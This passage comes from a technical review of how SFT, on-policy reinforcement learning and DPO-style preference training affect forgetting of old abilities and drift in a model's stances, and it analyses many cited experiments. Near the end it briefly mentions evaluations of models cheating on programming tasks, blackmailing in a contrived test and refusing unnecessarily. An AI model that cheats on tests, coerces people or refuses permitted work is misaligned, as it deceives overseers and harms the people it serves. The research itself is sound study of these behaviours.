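where B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and D is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. Drift on the new task can stand in for D only if the two tasks are similar enough. The bound describes the worst case and is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of just 0.0001 nats per token still allows a loss of 0.22. But it identifies the right quantity, and a model trained on number puzzles could drift a great deal on puzzles and hardly at all on history questions, or the reverse.

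### Why fresh answers might protect old abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning drifts less than SFT because it learns from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are correct. If it samples answers, keeps the correct ones and learns to reproduce them, its probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. SFT on a dataset that always gives the third answer also makes the model fully accurate, but the divergence is 1.61 nats.

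With a reward of 1 or 0, policy gradient training provably reaches the perfectly accurate policy nearest to its starting point, under two assumptions. Each update must fit the new target distribution almost exactly, and the set of available policies must have a mathematical shape that neural networks generally lack. Ordinary gradient steps also behave differently from the updates in the proof. In the simplest model, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the more common of two correct answers gains faster, so a starting ratio of 3 to 2 between them would grow, whereas the nearest policy would preserve it. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that GRPO and PPO tend to reach nearby solutions, but doesn't guarantee it.

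Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| | Learns from correct and wrong answers | Learns from correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the current model | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
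| Fixed answers from other models | SimPO | SFT |

REINFORCE kept old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. At the same accuracy, REINFORCE and GRPO, which are both on-policy, had also drifted much less than SimPO and SFT. Their advantage therefore seemed to come from training on answers freshly sampled from the model, rather than from using wrong answers as negative examples.

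SimPO is the closest of the four to DPO, which also learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. But SimPO has no reference model, and the version in this experiment used the loss

−log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) − 1 ),

without the original method's division by answer length. A pair's weight in this loss falls to 0.1 once the preferred answer leads by 3.2 nats, whereas in DPO at β = 0.1 the lead has to grow by 22 nats. This SimPO loss therefore pushes a pair further than DPO would if the preferred answer starts more than about 19 nats behind, and less far otherwise. The learning rates were also at least ten times the rate in the original DPO experiments. One model and one task with this loss are weak evidence about DPO.

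Lai and colleagues offered another cause in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). Chen and colleagues summarise it as implicit regularisation from the way the algorithm estimates advantages, and Shenfeld and colleagues as learning from negative examples. Both groups reject this explanation, and their strongest evidence is that REINFORCE forgets little even though it doesn't use GRPO's advantage estimates.

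The results for the larger models do not rule out Lai and colleagues' explanation. On Countdown, the Llama model gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, so training with REINFORCE had less opportunity to cause forgetting. On IFEval, where the two methods produced similar gains, scores on other tasks fell 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Training on fresh answers may explain most of the protection against forgetting, with the advantage estimate adding some.

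The KL penalty seems to matter less in these experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0) and found similar gains and losses, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recently the answers must be sampled to limit forgetting. When a model sampled answers once, before training, and then learned from the correct ones with SFT, it forgot a lot. When it sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused little forgetting. If the same holds for preference pairs, sampling them once from the reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO, would not be enough to limit forgetting, and iterative DPO should forget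 less than the offline version. These experiments did not test either prediction.

### Keeping an old mode while learning a new one

The usual description of the two KL divergences suggests that reinforcement learning should forget more than SFT. The reverse divergence used in reinforcement learning is "mode-seeking", meaning that a policy can concentrate on one cluster of good answers and lose the rest. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which is "mode-covering" because it penalises a policy for missing any cluster.

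Chen and colleagues use a simulation to show when this reasoning fails. They represent the old abilities and the new task as two bell curves on a line. If the policy is a single bell curve over the old curve, it can reach the new one only by moving or widening. By the time its overlap with the new curve has risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old curve has fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the usual description predicts.

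The result changes if the policy has two bell curves, one over the old cluster and a spare one nearer the new cluster. Reverse KL moves the spare curve to the new cluster and leaves the old curve nearly intact. Forward KL also takes probability away from the old curve, whose overlap with the old cluster falls by 0.12. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case more realistic because a large language model has many kinds of behaviour. But when they placed the spare curve further from the new cluster, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

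Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. In their simplest case, old and new behaviours do not overlap, the model already represents both perfectly, and training only has to choose w, the share of probability that goes to the old behaviour. SFT on new examples alone then has the loss

log(1/(1 − w)),

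which is lowest when w is zero. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they assume a target policy that keeps a share α of the old behaviour. The reverse divergence from that target is

w · log(w/α) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w)/(1 − α)),

which is lowest when w equals α. The table gives both quantities for α = 0.75.

| Share of old behaviour, w | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on new examples only | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0 |
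| Reverse KL from a target that is 75% old | 0 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.39 |

SFT removes the old behaviour, even though the model represents it perfectly, because any probability the model gives that behaviour is unavailable for the new examples. According to the theory, when the two behaviours overlap somewhat, reverse KL changes the old one only slightly, and the change shrinks exponentially as the distance between them grows.

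However, this comparison changes both the direction of the divergence and the contents of the target. The reinforcement learning target already contains the old behaviour, while the SFT data do not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a share of the SFT examples demonstrates the old behaviour, SFT retains that share. OpenAI's pretraining mix follows the same principle. In the non-overlapping case, a reverse divergence from the new behaviour alone would also push w to zero. The contents of the target therefore matter at least as much as the direction of the divergence.

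The theory also doesn't explain the main experimental result. GRPO preserved old abilities without a KL penalty, so its objective had no term that favoured the old behaviour. In the theory, old and new behaviours share a fixed total probability, so one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. But a language model produces maths answers and translations in response to different prompts, so learning one can damage the other only because both depend on the same parameters. The theory doesn't include these shared parameters.

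Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan do not analyse DPO. The closest method they analyse is OAPL, whose target is a reweighted version of a frozen reference policy, as DPO's is in theory. They find that how well OAPL protects old behaviour depends on how much of that behaviour the reference policy contains. The same should apply to DPO at its ideal optimum, but DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not control the answers outside that dataset.

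### Where on-policy training still forgets

The protection has limits in longer training sequences. Luo and colleagues trained models that process images and text on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, geometry and other maths, visual puzzles, and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones in pretraining, which would make those abilities easier to keep. They object to the experiments of Lai and colleagues for this reason, since the datasets used there were two to seven years older than the model.

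The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for the whole answer. CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

| Method | Accuracy right after learning each task, % | Accuracy after all five tasks, % | Average on other image tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
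| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GRPO lost about 11 points on the five tasks by the end of the sequence and 6 on the other tests. SFT lost about twice as much on both measures. These results agree with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but they contradict the idea that it is immune to forgetting.

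Luo and colleagues also conclude that GRPO's KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting, because it applies only to the current task. But for this model, the penalty cut forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5 and lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks by less than a point. They based their conclusion on the other model sizes, where the benefit was inconsistent.

CPO records which parameters moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them. It almost eliminated forgetting across the sequence of tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters barely helped and gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, so the choice of parameters mattered. Forgetting in on-policy training may therefore be avoidable without storing old data or relying on the usual KL penalty.

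Training on human preferences can also weaken earlier abilities when the answers are sampled from the current model. OpenAI's alignment tax came from PPO, and in Çağatan and colleagues' experiment the on-policy method RLOO also lowered scores on ability tests. Both used learned reward models, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues rewarded verifiably correct answers. A reward model can give higher scores to a style that hurts performance on other tests, and sampling from the current model does not correct this.

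### Direct measurements of forgetting under DPO

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive direct measurement of forgetting. They trained seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They then compared each model with its original version on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, languages, default style, instruction following and tool use.

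DPO caused less forgetting than SFT in a controlled comparison that used the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both. Scores fell by an average of 2.7% under DPO and 12.7% under SFT. DPO could also reverse some of the forgetting caused by SFT. In the Llama models, instruction following was 13.5% below its original level after SFT and 1.7% below it after a further DPO stage.

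These averages count shorter answers and less use of lists and tables as forgetting. SFT reduced the Gemma models' verbosity by 39.3%, which some users might prefer. But the methods ranked the same on abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. On legal data, SFT lowered the Llama models' reasoning scores by 8.2%, while DPO lowered them by 1.2%. SFT lowered knowledge and skills scores by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, while DPO largely preserved them. DPO did worst in languages other than English, where some models' scores fell by about 9%, but SFT lowered the Llama models' scores there by 29.4%.

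The main experiments used cautious settings for DPO, with a β of 0.1, a single pass over the data, and a learning rate of 0.0000002, a fifth of the rate in the original DPO experiments. The settings also list an "RPO α" of 0.2, which in common training software adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer and can limit likelihood displacement. Thede and colleagues chose the learning rates in these experiments so that DPO and SFT performed similarly on the new subject. This makes it less likely that DPO forgot less only because it learned less, but the results may not hold for DPO with a higher learning rate or without the added SFT loss.

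Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO on the medium-sized models with legal data. Its average forgetting was similar to DPO's, and some models lost more of their ability to follow instructions and formats. Because DPO used a fixed dataset, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that training on fresh answers from the model is what protects old abilities. The result also differs from the chemistry experiment, where SimPO, another offline method that learns from pairs, forgot as much as SFT.

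The reference model could explain the difference between DPO and SimPO. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) argue that the implicit regularisation in DPO's reward is an overlooked protection against forgetting. But DPO's much lower learning rates could also explain the difference, and no experiment here changes only the reference model.

Other direct measurements also show modest losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites a 2024 experiment by Fernando and colleagues in which SFT followed by DPO lowered MMLU performance by about 2%. Its own tests of widely used training pipelines found far less forgetting than research on sequences of unrelated tasks would suggest. Ordinary pipelines, in which developers mix many kinds of data, may therefore rarely cause as much forgetting as Luo and colleagues or Chen and colleagues measured under SFT.

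None of these experiments compares DPO with PPO. The closest evidence is *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where DPO lowered coding scores below the SFT model's on three of five datasets and PPO did so on none. DPO did better than PPO on truthfulness, so which method did better depended on the ability tested.

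## What happens to values and preferences learned earlier

A model's answers to questions about abortion or immigration can change even if its scores on ability tests stay the same. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes while training the same SFT models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model.

### Measuring a model's stance

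Bhatia and colleagues started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for the PRISM dataset. They removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. The model under test writes five answers to each question, and GPT-4o assigns probabilities to whether each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The averages of these three probabilities over a topic are the model's stance on it. Drift is the change in one of these averages over a training stage, so if average support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the drift in support is 0.20.

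The judge, GPT-4o, seems reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with it on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93% of 25,000 answers. But a model's average can stay the same even when its answers change, for example if it becomes more supportive on half of the questions about a topic and less supportive on the other half.

The first stage measured was SFT, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

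These changes follow the content of the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations are neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions. Developers normally use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so a model can acquire a stance at this stage without anyone choosing it.

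### Ordinary preference data

The researchers then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They concluded that all three methods caused minimal drift, though DPO caused slightly more than the other two. The table gives the drift after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: oppose | DPO: support | DPO: oppose | SimPO: support | SimPO: oppose |
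|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.03 |

These figures do not support the claim about DPO. DPO shifted stances the most on abortion, but on climate action it raised support by only 0.01, compared with 0.20 for PPO. The total variation between the stances before and after training averages 0.12 for both PPO and DPO, and 0.19 for SimPO. The methods differed more in the direction of the shift than in its size. PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO turned them mostly into opposing ones on immigration and climate action.

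Some of these changes were also too large to call "minimal". PPO and SimPO both raised support for climate action by more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. A preference for fuller answers might explain part of this, because a model that stops refusing has to address the topic. With only 50 questions per topic, though, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drift to the data. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Such pairs provide little training signal for changing a model's stance.

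### Training on opposed answers

To test this explanation, the researchers took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. They made two versions of the dataset, labeling every supporting answer as preferred in one and every opposing answer as preferred in the other.

PPO hardly changed the WildChat-trained Llama model's stance on immigration. Support changed by 0.00 when the labels favoured support and by −0.02 when they favoured opposition. When the labels favoured support, DPO raised it by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. When they favoured opposition, DPO raised opposition by 0.46, mostly in place of neutral answers, and support fell by only 0.06.

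Bhatia and colleagues infer that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already leans towards, but only partly instils a stance the model doesn't lean towards. The results for all 11 topics are more mixed. The table gives the average drift in the stance the labels favoured, calculated from the results for each topic.

| SFT data and model | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama 3B | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
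| WildChat, Llama 3B | Opposition | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B | Opposition | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The Qwen model trained on WildChat fits the claim, but the Llama model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. On abortion, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.84 or its opposition by 0.90, depending on the labels. The share of neutral answers fell by 86 percentage points, so at least 86% of its answers must have been neutral before DPO. SFT had therefore made the model strongly neutral, and DPO removed almost all of that neutrality in either direction.

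Simple arithmetic explains the asymmetry better than the researchers' account does. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by ten, a stance that starts at 30% rises to 81%, while one that starts at 2% rises only to 17%. The researchers say that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the preferred answer a high probability, but the loss gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start, however likely its answers are.

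The Alpaca rows contradict the general conclusion that PPO preserves what SFT has taught. When the labels favoured opposition, PPO moved the model further than DPO did, lowering support on immigration by 0.35 and raising opposition by 0.37. However, the paper prints exactly the same drifts for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model the numbers belong to.

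### Whether the KL penalty explains PPO's small drift

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty. But PPO's β was 0.05 and DPO's was 0.1, so PPO had the weaker nominal penalty. The two values are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale, which nobody checked. With β at 0.05, if the reward model scored supporting answers just one point above opposing ones, the optimal policy would multiply their relative odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The penalty could therefore keep the policy stable only if the reward model scored the two sides almost equally.

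Another possible cause is that PPO learns only from answers it samples. A model that nearly always stays neutral gives PPO few opposing answers to reinforce, whereas DPO's dataset supplies them. This may have mattered on abortion, but it cannot explain the result for climate action. DPO lowered the Llama model's support for climate action by 0.40 with one set of labels and raised it by 0.44 with the other, so support must have started between 0.40 and 0.56. PPO therefore had plenty of answers with and without support to compare, yet labels favouring support raised it by only 0.05.

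That leaves the reward model as a possible explanation. The researchers trained it for one pass over the pairs, about 74 updates at their batch size, and do not report how often it ranked unseen pairs correctly. It must have learned the labels in the Alpaca runs, because PPO moved the language model in the direction of those labels. It may not have learned them in the WildChat runs, so the near-zero drift there is weak evidence that PPO preserves a model's values.

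The learning rates also differed. DPO's was 0.00001, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO and ten times the rate in the original DPO experiments. The higher rate could account for much of DPO's lead, especially over SimPO, which uses the same kind of loss on the same pairs.

Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute SimPO's smaller drift to its target margin, arguing that a pair has less effect on training once it reaches the margin. But with their settings, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 only when the preferred answer's log-probability leads by about 1.35 nats per token, or 270 nats for answers of 200 tokens. They also found that changing the margin made little difference to the drift, which would be surprising if the margin stopped training.

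They report that a smaller β allows more drift in PPO, as the theory predicts, but keeps the model closer to its reference in DPO. They say that a series of DPO runs with different β values confirms this. However, the theory predicts more drift with a smaller β for both methods, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues confirmed this for DPO in their 2024 over-optimisation experiments, where a smaller β led to a larger KL divergence.

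Bhatia and colleagues tracked the share of supporting answers rather than the KL divergence, so their runs do not settle the question. A model with a very small β could drift far from its reference, for example into badly written text, without taking the favoured stance more often. The statement could also be a mistake. Either way, it gives developers no good reason to lower β to try to preserve a model's values.

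### One preference after another

Developers often add new goals to a model that has already had preference training. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the first goal when both stages use DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four pairs of goals, in both orders, updating only small added matrices equal to about 1% of the model's parameters. They set β to 0.3 and made one pass over at most 9,000 preference pairs in each stage.

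The second stage used the model from the first stage as its reference, as in many practical pipelines. To compare stages, the researchers measured everything against the original model. The margin and accuracy columns in the table describe only the first goal. The margin is the average implicit reward of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, so an untrained model would score 50%.

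| Data | First goal, then second | Margin after each stage | Accuracy after each stage, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 0.93, 0.71 | 67.0, 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 0.73, 0.23 | 66.1, 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, coherent | 4.05, 3.78 | 86.1, 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, verbose | 0.93, 0.72 | 66.0, 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 14.07, 16.93 | 95.6, 95.9 |
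| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 0.62, 1.23 | 67.3, 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, honesty | 8.20, 15.11 | 85.1, 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction following | 5.33, 13.11 | 82.4, 84.1 |

The largest loss was in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, where later training on harmlessness removed 68.8% of the margin. In the opposite order, harmlessness lost 23.6% of its margin. The two goals already interfered in the first stage. Training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, leaving the model worse than the original at telling helpful answers from unhelpful ones.

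On UltraFeedback, the second stage of training improved performance on the first goal. The two goals may overlap heavily, because training on instruction following alone gave 84.3% accuracy on honesty, slightly more than training on honesty itself. This shows that closely related goals can reinforce each other, but it is little evidence of how well a model keeps a preference that the new data do not also support.

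In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that started with helpfulness, the margin doubled while accuracy fell by ten points. The two measures can diverge because DPO sets no upper limit on the gap between two answers, so very large gains on some pairs can raise the average margin while many other pairs get worse. A harmlessness margin of 14.07 on this dataset, at β = 0.3, means that the odds of a typical preferred answer have grown by a factor of about 10²⁰.

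Bhandari and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the gradients of the two goals during the second stage. If the goals pushed the parameters in opposite directions, the cosine between their gradients would be close to −1. It was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, which the researchers take as evidence against direct conflict.

This test is not decisive, because a gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, and two noisy vectors with 84 million entries will be nearly perpendicular even if their underlying directions oppose each other. Each run also had only five to eight measurements. The most negative cosine, −0.007, came from the run with the largest loss of margin, so some direct conflict remains possible.

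The experiment used one model and one random seed. It had no PPO runs, so it cannot show whether PPO would preserve the first goal better. It also scored existing answers rather than new ones, and under DPO a model's behaviour may not match its rankings. For example, training on preferred refusals made models refuse less often. A 69% loss of margin on helpfulness therefore does not mean that the model's own answers became 69% less helpful.

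### How much the SFT stage decides

Evidence from production models also suggests that SFT sets much of a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only SFT on Gemini's usual data after pre-training. The tests covered moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, cheating on programming tasks and responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly in all of them, which surprised the researchers.

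They caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader of Google DeepMind's post pointed out that the comparison leaves out the models before SFT, so it cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of pre-training. Another suggested that the company's safety training in the reinforcement learning stage might be ineffective. The later stages changed little in this pipeline, but they might change more in others. If the SFT examples came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, some of its influence would also arrive through the data.

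A behaviour can be hard to fix even when the training stage that caused it is known. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), the same Google DeepMind team reports that removing SFT examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more qualified picture. Its developers, who trained a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, agree that behaviour after SFT is a useful guide to the final model, but they found that GRPO could change how common a behaviour was "dramatically". They describe the change with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

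rate of change in a behaviour's log-odds ≈ 2k · g · p · (1 − p).

Here p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, g is how much more reward those answers earn than the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations, and k is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour that earns more reward spreads, one that earns less dies out, and one that doesn't affect the reward stays as common as it was after SFT. The last case matches Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for small drift on ordinary preference data, where an answer's stance hardly affects whether it is preferred.

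Because of the factor p · (1 − p), the effect of on-policy training depends on how common a behaviour is at the start. The factor is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all answers and about 0.01 for one that appears in a hundredth of them, so the log-odds of the rare behaviour change 25 times more slowly at first. For example, Reflection AI's model almost never admitted ignorance, so the developers had to add SFT examples of this behaviour before GRPO could reinforce it.

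Reflection AI fitted the constant on a single run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best of several sampled answers. The evidence on behaviours is narrower than this large test of rewards, but the equation did predict whether particular faults, such as needless formatting, would increase or decrease under different reward functions.

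SFT can also affect later training in ways that don't show at first. When Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its SFT conversations to be more concise, the model's initial score for conversation did not change, but it rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. In DPO, the SFT model also serves as the reference. *Select Before Use* (2026) proposes a way to choose among candidate references without training on each, and reports a relative improvement of up to 67.6% in length-corrected win rate on one popular recipe.

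The order of the stages matters too. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) trained instruction-tuned models on new tasks. SFT substantially changed their earlier behaviour, mostly in safety and in how well users could control them. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improved task accuracy with much smaller changes. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. found the same pattern for abilities. A later round of SFT can therefore undo values from an earlier stage, even if preference training would have preserved them.

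Reinforcement learning may be a poor way to repair damage from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model went through up to 32 passes of SFT on maths. Reinforcement learning then moved its parameters far less than SFT had, so the researchers infer that reinforcement learning is unlikely to reverse heavy distortion from SFT. But Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that how far parameters move is an unreliable guide to how much behaviour changes.
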